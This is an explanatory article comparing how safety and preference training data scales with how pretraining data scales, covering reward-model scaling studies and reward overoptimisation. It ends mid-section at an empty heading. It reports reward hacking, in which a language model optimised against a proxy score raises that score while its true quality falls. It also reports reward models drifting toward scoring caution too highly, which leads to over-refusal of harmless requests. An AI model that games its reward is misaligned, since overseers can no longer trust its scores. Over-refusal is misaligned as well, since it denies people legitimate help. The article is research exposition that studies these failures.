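# Does Safety and Preference Training Data Follow the Same Scaling Laws as Capability Data?

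## What are scaling laws, and what would it mean for safety data to follow them?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws describe the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to continue a piece of text. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to predict how well a much larger model will perform before they train it.

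Developers also train these models on safety and preference data, which includes harmful requests paired with refusals, pairs of answers marked to show which is better, and passages labeled harmful or harmless. Each item costs far more than a page of web text because a person or another model has to write or judge it. So it matters how quickly models improve as developers add this data, and whether the rate is similar for capability data, meaning the text and exercises that teach a model facts, languages or programming.

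### The stages of training and their units of data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Researchers measure the amount of data in tokens and usually measure performance by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A lower loss is better, but even a perfect predictor would have some loss because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.

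The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives a sense of the relative sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", a shorter run of the same kind on text richer in mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger model, these stages and an extension to long documents took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine days.

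Training after pretraining starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the unit of data is an example, made up of a prompt and a good answer. The model still learns by predicting tokens, though developers commonly count only the answer's tokens. Refusal training is often just supervised fine-tuning with examples that pair harmful prompts with safe refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which mixes these examples with ordinary prompts and answers.

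Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new answers, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, the model writes three answers to a harmful prompt and a second model judges them. If one is a refusal and another is unsafe, they form a safety pair, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the unsafe one as the rejected answer.

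Dataset sizes given in tokens, examples and pairs are hard to compare, but converting examples to tokens helps. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety material between pretraining and fine-tuning. Its smaller collection has 181,568 records of about 580 tokens each, or roughly 105 million tokens. That is large for a set of safety examples, but Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 56,000 times larger.

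### The two pretraining laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data was the bottleneck, the loss L followed a power law in the number of tokens D:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

In a power law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by the same factor, which depends on the exponent. Here the exponent is 0.095, so ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80. Under this formula, the loss keeps falling toward zero as data grows, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before reaching zero.

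Two years later a team at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters. The first term is the floor, the unpredictability of text itself. The second is the price of a limited model and the third the price of limited data. Their own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, had 1.4 trillion tokens. With the unrounded exponents, the formula gives it a loss of about 1.92, made up of 1.69 of floor, 0.09 for limited size and 0.14 for limited data. Ten times more text would nearly halve that last 0.14 and yet lower the whole loss by less than 4%. For this reason it makes a great difference whether an exponent describes the total error or only the reducible part, the part above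 the floor.

Both laws have needed correction, and they gave different answers about how to use a growing compute budget. Kaplan's team favoured larger models over more text, while Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow in equal proportion. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the gap to two choices in the earlier study. Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and it used small models, for which that omission matters. When Pearce and Song applied the same two choices to Hoffmann's formula, they got nearly the same result as Kaplan's team.

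Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted Hoffmann's curve in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 data points reconstructed from a published figure, and got a data exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. The original team confirmed that their exponent was off because their fitting program had stopped too early. Their advice on budgets still holds because the exponents for size and data are about equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as the budget grows (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025).

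More recent work has challenged the form of the equation. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and data as though neither influenced the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its predictions are least accurate when the two are out of balance, and that adding one exponent to link them cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula also becomes less accurate as the gap widens between the small runs used to fit it and the large run being predicted.

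*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives reason for caution when comparing exponents. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to larger scales, those curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. These were pretraining studies with far more runs than most safety experiments have, so a safety paper that reports an exponent to two decimal places from half a dozen dataset sizes deserves some suspicion.

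Fine-tuning can also follow a power law. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, using up to 25 million examples, and again found a power law with a floor. A small set of examples gave decent results, and more examples kept helping. The exponent varied with the task and was often much higher when they updated the whole model than when they trained a small add-on. We can therefore compare safety training with both pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning, which is closer to it in size and method.

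### What an exponent costs

If the reducible error falls as n^−b, where n is the amount of data, a developer needs 10^(1/b) times as much data to cut that error to a tenth.

At an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold cut in the error that more data can remove takes 100 times as much data. Hoffmann's team cites 0.5 as the best rate theoretically possible for this type of training. The same cut takes about 3,700 times as much data at the team's own rounded exponent of 0.28, about 540 times at the corrected 0.366, and about 34 billion times at 0.095. A developer who starts with 1,000 refusal examples would need 100,000 at 0.5, 3.7 million at 0.28, and an infeasible 34 trillion at 0.095.

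The last number is slightly unfair to Kaplan's law. Its formula has no floor, so the tenfold cut applies to the whole loss, much of which no amount of data could remove. But the arithmetic holds for any quantity that does fall with such a small exponent, and the step from 540 to 3,700 shows how much a fitting error can change the estimate.

### Four shapes a safety curve could take

Error isn't guaranteed to fall as a power law as training data grows. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed decades of work on how error falls with training data and found no universal form. The table lists four candidate forms that matter for safety data, where n is the number of examples and a, b, c and m are constants to fit.

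| Shape | Error after n examples | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | a · n^−b + c | Divides the reducible error by 10^b, every time |
| Logarithmic growth | c − a · log n | Takes off the same number of points, every time |
| Fast approach to a floor | a · e^(−bn) + c | Removes almost everything above the floor, then nothing |
| Threshold | a / (1 + e^(b(n − m))) + c | Little change while n stays well below m, then a collapse |

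The practical advice differs from row to row. With a power law, a developer can work out how much more data the next improvement will take. Logarithmic growth looks similar to a power law over a short range, but it can't last, because an error rate can't go below zero. Viering and Loog call the form suspect for any bounded score. If the curve drops fast to a floor, more examples of the same kind won't help, and the remaining failures need a different remedy. A threshold is the worst case for small pilot studies, since a pilot with too little data to reach it would make the data look ineffective.

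*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers a simple model of why different kinds of data give differently shaped learning curves. Situations arrive at random, each with its own probability, and the learner masters a situation by seeing it once. The error is the chance that the next situation is new. If there are 100 kinds of harmful request, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, to about 10% after 230 examples and 1% after 460. If a few kinds are common and the rest form a long tail of rare ones, new kinds keep turning up and the error falls as a power law. A threshold-like curve appears when mastering each situation makes the next one easier to learn.

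The model leaves out generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges. This is a large omission, because a language model that has learned to refuse a request for one poison recipe will probably refuse requests for others it hasn't seen. Still, Novikov's model gives a reason to expect that how safety data scales depends on how varied the dangerous situations are, as well as on how the language model learns. Several different mechanisms produce the same curve, so a power law in refusals would not show that refusal and text prediction work alike inside a language model.

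The evidence for power laws is also a bit weaker than their fame suggests. Viering and Loog complain that studies of large neural networks often fitted a power law without testing alternatives. An older comparison tested several formulas on 121 datasets, using a simpler learning method. At least one formula fitted well in 86 cases. Of those, an exponential with a floor fitted best in 64 and a power law in 13. In some published learning curves, performance even gets worse with more data.

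### Loss, accuracy, reward and violation rate

Pretraining laws describe loss. Safety studies mostly report something else, and the choice can change the shape of the curve.

Loss changes with even small shifts in probability, while accuracy counts right answers and so changes only when a shift is large enough to change an answer. Reward is the score that a reward model gives, on a scale with no natural zero. The violation rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of test prompts on which a model does what it should not. No general rule converts an exponent for one of these measures into an exponent for another.

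Researchers can sometimes link loss to accuracy on a particular test. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models and measured them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Loss fell smoothly as computation increased, and accuracy followed loss along an S-shaped curve. But the strength of the relationship between scale and loss depended on the question format. Scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when the models answered with a letter and 68% when they had to continue with the text of the answer.

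Steady improvement can look like a plateau when a score has a ceiling. If a model's violation rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, each step is a tenfold improvement. But if the same results are reported as safety scores of 90, 99 and 99.9, progress appears to stop on a chart. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found this effect in safety monitors, which are classifiers that flag harmful content. It used a standard measure called AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, which cannot exceed 1. As models get larger, the AUROC curve flattens as it approaches 1, but the distance from 1 falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, from 0.18 to 0.056.

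Scoring can also make steady progress look like a threshold. Suppose an attacker gets 20 independent tries at each harmful request, and the test counts a violation if any try works. If each try succeeds half the time, the attacker almost always wins. At 10% per try, the attacker wins 88% of the time; at 1%, 18%; and at 0.1%, 2%. The per-try rate falls tenfold in each of the last two steps, but the reported rate stays high until the per-try rate reaches 10% and then drops sharply. Novikov makes the more general point that pass/fail scoring can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one.

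If a test is too small, a model's violation rate can appear to have reached zero when it hasn't. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% will get through 200 prompts without a violation about four times in five. Averaging can also hide differences between types of risk. Held and colleagues found that risky tendencies related to capability and influence grew over pretraining while adversarial ones did not, a difference that one combined score would have blurred.

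### Same shape or same amount?

People who ask whether safety data "scales like" capability data may want to know whether the curve is a power law, and with what exponent, or how many examples a model needs before it behaves acceptably. In the expression a · n^−b, the exponent is b, but the number of examples needed also depends on a, which can differ enormously between two tasks with the same b.

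In practice, the exponent and the constant can change separately. Viering and Loog describe work by Hestness and colleagues across translation, language modelling, images and speech, in which the exponent depended mostly on the domain and network design mainly changed the constant in front. The choice of unit also affects only the constant. If refusal examples average 580 tokens, counting tokens instead of examples multiplies n by 580 and leaves the exponent unchanged.

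Suppose that translation needs a million examples to reach an error of 1% and refusal needs a thousand, and that both follow a power law with an exponent of 0.28 and no floor. To reach 0.1%, each would need about 3,700 times as much data, or 3.7 billion examples for translation and 3.7 million for refusal. If refusal instead followed the exponential curve from Novikov's model, with the same 1% error at a thousand examples, it would need only 500 more to reach 0.1%.

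## Do reward models improve with more preference data?

Reward models improve slowly as developers add preference pairs, and on some kinds of test they hardly improve at all. Researchers have trained them on anywhere from a few thousand to tens of millions of pairs and have found several different scaling curves.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score for an answer. Annotators choose the better of two answers but don't score them, so training needs a rule that turns the model's two scores into a prediction of that choice.

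The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If a reward model gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B, the rule predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss on each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected), and training lowers its average over all pairs.

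Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 82%. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. This correction is about four and a half times as strong as the one when the annotator picks A, because its size is proportional to the probability the model gave the answer the annotator rejected. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, which is the expected loss for a model that has learned nothing.

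Researchers report either this loss or the accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the chosen answer got the higher score. The loss can rise while the accuracy stays the same. For example, a reward model that puts three pairs out of four in the right order has an average loss of 0.56 if its two scores always differ by 1. If they always differ by 3, the accuracy is still 75% but the loss is 0.80, which is worse than guessing. A rising loss can therefore mean that a model is getting more pairs wrong, or just that it is becoming overconfident.

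### A few points for every tenfold increase

An early scaling formula for reward models came from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model, look at two answers at each turn and pick the more helpful one. In a separate task the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The main experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs, with reward models in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On the helpfulness pairs alone, accuracy roughly followed

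accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of pairs.

The paper doesn't state the logarithm's base with the formula, but it gives log(64) as about 4.2 elsewhere, so the logarithm is natural. Ten times more pairs then adds 0.015 × 2.30, or about 3.5 percentage points, and ten times more parameters adds 1.6. A model with 100 billion parameters would go from 72% at 80,000 pairs to 75.5% at 800,000. Each doubling of the data adds about one point, close to an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for summarisation, cited in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024). With a base-10 logarithm, a doubling would add less than half a point.

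This logarithmic growth can't continue indefinitely. The formula reaches 100% at about ten trillion pairs, and the real curve must flatten long before that. Even the figure for 800,000 pairs is an extrapolation, since the team had fewer than 100,000 to fit. The team also trained each model in a single pass and estimated the effect of data from its learning curve, so each model size contributes one run rather than separate runs on datasets of different sizes.

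The formula covers helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues give none for harmlessness. When they mixed the two kinds of pairs, the trends became less regular, probably because the conversations in which workers provoked the model came from a different distribution. Reward models that had learned mainly one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A separate dataset of summaries gave even stranger curves, with a sharp change somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The team tentatively attributed this to the data having been generated by a model with 6 billion parameters.

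Shen and colleagues measured the effect of safety pairs directly. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The largest average gain per doubling of the data, 2.4% to 4.7%, came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. That is more than twice the rate in Bai's formula. But on RewardBench, an outside test, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. In its safety category, models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than models trained on 140,000 pairs from the Anthropic data. So safety pairs seem to improve reward models quickly when the test resembles the pairs, and a small relevant set can help more than a big general one.

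Reward models are used to train language models. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the reward that a language model gains from this training grows even more slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Hiring people to label millions of pairs is expensive. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead built about 15 million preference pairs from user votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites dominated by programming and mathematics. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes and treated the one with the higher net vote as the chosen answer. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the pairs, using each pair once.

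They chose Stack Exchange because it clearly beat Reddit and Quora in a trial with 800,000 pairs from each forum. Within Stack Exchange, the topic hardly mattered. A model trained only on the mathematics site predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained on all of its sites.

The tests fell into three groups. In the first, one of the answers contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a fluent reply to the wrong question. The second used questions with right answers, in coding, mathematics, science and following precise instructions. The third used subjective preferences from crowdworkers, trained annotators or GPT-4. The table shows how test loss changed as the number of training pairs grew, and includes two safety tests that the team reported separately.

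| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (three test sets) | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law | Falls as a power law |
| Right answers (six test sets) | No improvement on any | Falls weakly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all |
| Subjective preferences (three test sets) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |
| RewardBench safety | Keeps falling | Falls, then flattens | Falls, then flattens |
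| RMB harmlessness | Falls | Flattens | Rises |

In the top row, which is the closest match to pretraining, reward models of every size got steadily better at spotting a planted flaw as data increased. Wang and colleagues concluded that some well-known weaknesses of reward models, such as giving high scores to polished but unfaithful answers, may come from too little training data. They give no exponents for these curves, so the curves can't be compared directly with Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28.

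In the second row, the benefit of more data depended on model size. More pairs made the 7B model worse on a hard science test and a hard coding test, while the 72B model improved on both. A developer who ran only the small models would have concluded that more preference data doesn't help on these tasks. The largest model's training loss fell smoothly with the logarithm of the data until about 12.6 million pairs, when it dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. This was a single run, so the evidence is limited, but a study that stopped at 10 million pairs would have missed the drop.

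The loss on subjective preferences soon levelled off or even rose, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one. This is a problem because people most often want reward models for subjective preferences. Nobody can write a rule for whether advice is tactful, while code and mathematics often have automatic checkers.

### More data, worse on harmlessness

RewardBench's safety questions were easy, and the two larger models passed 90% accuracy, so they had little room to improve. On RMB's harmlessness questions, the trend got worse as the model got bigger.

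A third test, RM-Bench, helps to explain why, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. The loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, but the loss on the harmless ones rose late in training. The reward models had begun to score caution too highly, which is the reward-model version of over-refusal. RMB's harmlessness set contains both kinds of request, so the rising loss on harmless requests can outweigh the improvement on harmful ones. Wang and colleagues speculate that the models may have picked up a real ambiguity, since a question about weapons in a video game could yield knowledge that applies to real ones. It's also possible that votes on programming answers don't contain much information about when to refuse.

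In the same paper, the team also trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, with no forum training beforehand. As dataset size increased, the 72B model's accuracy on pairs drawn from a broad knowledge exam rose from 70% to 72% to 79%. Accuracy on RMB harmlessness was 69%, 70% and 60% for the 72B model, and 73%, 70% and 63% for the 7B model. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the numbers don't form a scaling curve. But they show that a reward model trained on over a hundred times more preference data can be clearly better at judging knowledge and worse at judging harm.

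### How annotators cap the curve

Two people comparing the same pair of answers often disagree. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed 73% of the time when judging answers to general instructions. In the Anthropic study, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 sampled pairs.

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels, and the limit can be roughly estimated from how often they agree. If every pair is equally contentious and each annotator picks the majority's favourite with probability q, two annotators will both pick it or both miss it with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 73% then makes q about 0.84, so a perfect reward model, one that always identified the majority's favourite, would match about 84% of individual labels. If instead some pairs are obvious and the rest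 are coin flips, the limit is 73%. The real limit is probably between these two figures.

This ceiling corresponds to the floor in Hoffmann's formula, and it makes Bai's result hard to compare with pretraining. In Bai's formula, ten times more pairs cuts the error from 28% to about 24.5%. The total error shrinks by a factor of only 1.14, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.06 over that range. But if annotator disagreement accounts for 16 points of the error, the reducible part falls from 12 points to 8.5, and the exponent is about 0.15. If disagreement accounts for 22 points, the exponent is about 0.37, close to the corrected exponent for Hoffmann's law. We can't tell whether preference data scales more slowly than text without measuring how much the annotators disagree.

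Reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors. Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped a share of the labels and found that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30% to 40%. The Bradley-Terry rule explains why. If 90% of annotators would choose answer A and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, 66% of the labels still favour A. The reward model becomes less confident but still ranks the two answers correctly, and more data can average out the remaining noise. In the worst case, though, a 7B model trained on the Anthropic data kept only 79% of its peak accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped. At that rate, a model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

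Biases that annotators share are more troublesome, because more labels of the same kind only teach the model those biases more precisely. Length is the best-documented example. On held-out forum pairs, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to vote for longer answers and that their reward models exaggerated this tendency, especially early in training. When people chose the longer answer, the models were right 82% of the time almost from the start. When they chose the shorter one, accuracy began at 57% and rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data.

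This is also their main explanation for the flat results on subjective preferences. As the models relied less on length and formatting, they agreed less with raters who still rewarded both. To test this, the team added length and three kinds of formatting (lists, headers and bold text) to the formula that predicts the rater's choice, so that a reward model was no longer penalized for ignoring them. The adjustment changed the results a lot for labels from crowdworkers and GPT-4, but very little for labels from trained annotators working under strict quality control. It also put the 72B model ahead of the 7B one on most of the subjective tests. But the loss still didn't fall with more training data, so style explains at most part of the plateau, and Wang and colleagues leave the rest as an open question.

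Reward models' poor test results are partly due to errors in the tests. In one case, a user asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The rater chose a false proof over an answer with a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The reward model scored the correct answer at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84. Under the rater's label, this gave a loss of 2.67, nearly four times the loss for guessing. With enough pairs like that in a test set, a reward model that learns mathematics will appear to get worse.

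### Curated pairs against raw pairs

If bad labels keep the curve low, cleaning them should help more than adding new ones. Skywork AI tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gathering 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million after curation. People checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeatedly searched for pairs to label that resembled those the current reward model got wrong. In the last stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs with no further human work.

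The team compared the effects of adding raw and curated data, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million raw pairs did not improve the reward model over the starting one. With curated pairs, performance kept rising, and the largest gains came in the last stage, which added the most data. Training on about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture was enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

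The team also measured the parts of one round of curation separately. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which could easily be chance. Human curation added 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools for checking facts and code, raised it to 3.2. The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each set-up, and the choice of subset alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the labels made without notes or tools may have added nothing. The gain from the full protocol was nearly as large as the gain Bai's formula gives for ten times more pairs, although the two used different tests.

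Harmlessness improved too. On a harder version of the RMB test, in which the reward model must score the best answer above several others, Skywork's previous 8B model scored 56.8% on harmlessness and the new one 82.8%. Helpfulness rose to almost the same level, 82.3%. So the decline that Wang and colleagues saw with forum votes doesn't happen with all preference data. Skywork's data came from far more varied sources and probably included many more comparisons relevant to harmful requests.

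Liu and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs discarded during curation and added those pairs back. Harmlessness accuracy rose again, to 86.6%. This is evidence that quantity matters as well as quality, since the extra pairs helped once their labels were corrected.

It is less clear whether labels that a filter rejects are actually wrong. Wang and colleagues ran a similar filter over their forum data, dropping pairs whose votes contradicted the rankings of an existing 72B reward model. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 on Stack Exchange data. They also trained a model on the rejected pairs alone. Its rankings were nearly the opposite of the filter's, and it was wrong about as often as the other models were right. They concluded that filtering mostly trains the new model to reproduce the filter's rankings,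 and that apparent contradictions in the votes may be real differences between people that a model ought to learn from.

Both views are partly right. When a rater mistakes a false proof for a true one, correcting the label loses nothing. But a preference for short answers over long ones isn't an error, so filtering it out makes the data more uniform without making it more accurate. The Stack Exchange result also shows that "raw" data varies widely in how much curation it has already had, since the site's moderators and voters had done much of the same work as Skywork. The evidence so far suggests that label quality comes first, and that more data helps once the labels are good.

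Another way around the cost of labels is to use comparisons that need no human judgement. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, which generates answers from many language models and trains a reward model to tell whether two answers came from the same one. The loss is again Bradley-Terry, and it trains the reward model to score a pair of answers from the same language model higher than a pair from different ones. The reward model learns from human rankings only after this stage. In use, it scores an answer by how closely it matches a good reference answer.

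For five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on ample data, the loss again followed power laws, 0.9 · N^−0.0425 in the number of parameters N and 2.4 · C^−0.0342 in the amount of computation C. The fits are close, but the exponents are so small that ten times more computation lowers the loss by less than 8%. The loss measures how well the model tells language models apart, so a lower value doesn't guarantee better predictions of what people prefer. The finished 1.8B and 7B versions predicted human choices about equally well, although the larger one was clearly better for training other models.

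The 7B version still beat a fine-tuned 72B WorldPM model by 5.8 points on average in predicting preferences. Dou and colleagues achieved this by scaling up the comparisons that a computer can label for free. They fitted power laws only to that stage, not to the human rankings that followed.

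## How much does more preference data improve the model trained on it?

More preference data improves the language model trained on it, but the improvement grows very slowly, and too much optimisation can undo it. This is partly because the reward model is an intermediate step in training, and a gain in its accuracy doesn't produce an equal gain in the language model.

### From reward model to language model

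Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the reward model also scores the language model's answers, but training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

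A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will work in best-of-n sampling, but not in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the RewardBench test, used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's score on the new test and the quality of its picks was 0.87. *RewardBench 2* also trained language models with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality.

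Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. They proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks those answers perfectly. In one experiment, they took a perfectly accurate reward model and moved its scores closer together. A language model trained on those scores improved much more slowly than models trained with reward models that ranked only about 65% of its answer pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

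Optimising a language model too hard against a reward model's imperfect score can also make the language model worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. At first, true quality rises with the score, but later the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

The more answers a reward model has to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one gets a high score by mistake. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to choose among its answers. With 10 answers to choose from, the reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado as a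 swirling cloud full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90.

### KL divergence

To study overoptimisation, researchers need to measure how far optimisation has moved a language model from where it started. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimised model and the original model give to the same answers:

KL = average of ln(P_optimised(answer) / P_original(answer))

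The KL is an average over answers from the optimised model, measured in nats. It is zero if optimisation hasn't changed the model's answer probabilities. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the optimised model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. The KL is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

Best-of-n sampling also has a KL, because it changes which answers users see. The standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the model close to the original. A limit on the KL is called a divergence budget.

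The measure works best for comparing runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A model can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases the KL without making the answers better or worse.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy. They treated the gold model's score as true quality, so they could see exactly where quality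 stopped rising.

If d is the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score R followed

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial rise and β sets how quickly overoptimisation eats into it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

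Random errors in the proxy's scores can't easily explain the fall. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in score is real, so true quality still rises. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse on the kinds of answer that optimisation favours. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

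More preference data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data made little difference. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

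Gao and colleagues couldn't turn this into a scaling law for data. The constants α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size, but followed no such clean trend as the number of comparisons grew.

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When KL was loosely limited, models tended to do best after training on a quarter of the preference pairs and got worse over the rest. Each further pair also moved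 the model further from its starting point, so this doesn't mean that a smaller dataset is better. Researchers have to separate the effect of data from the effect of divergence.

### The square root of a logarithm

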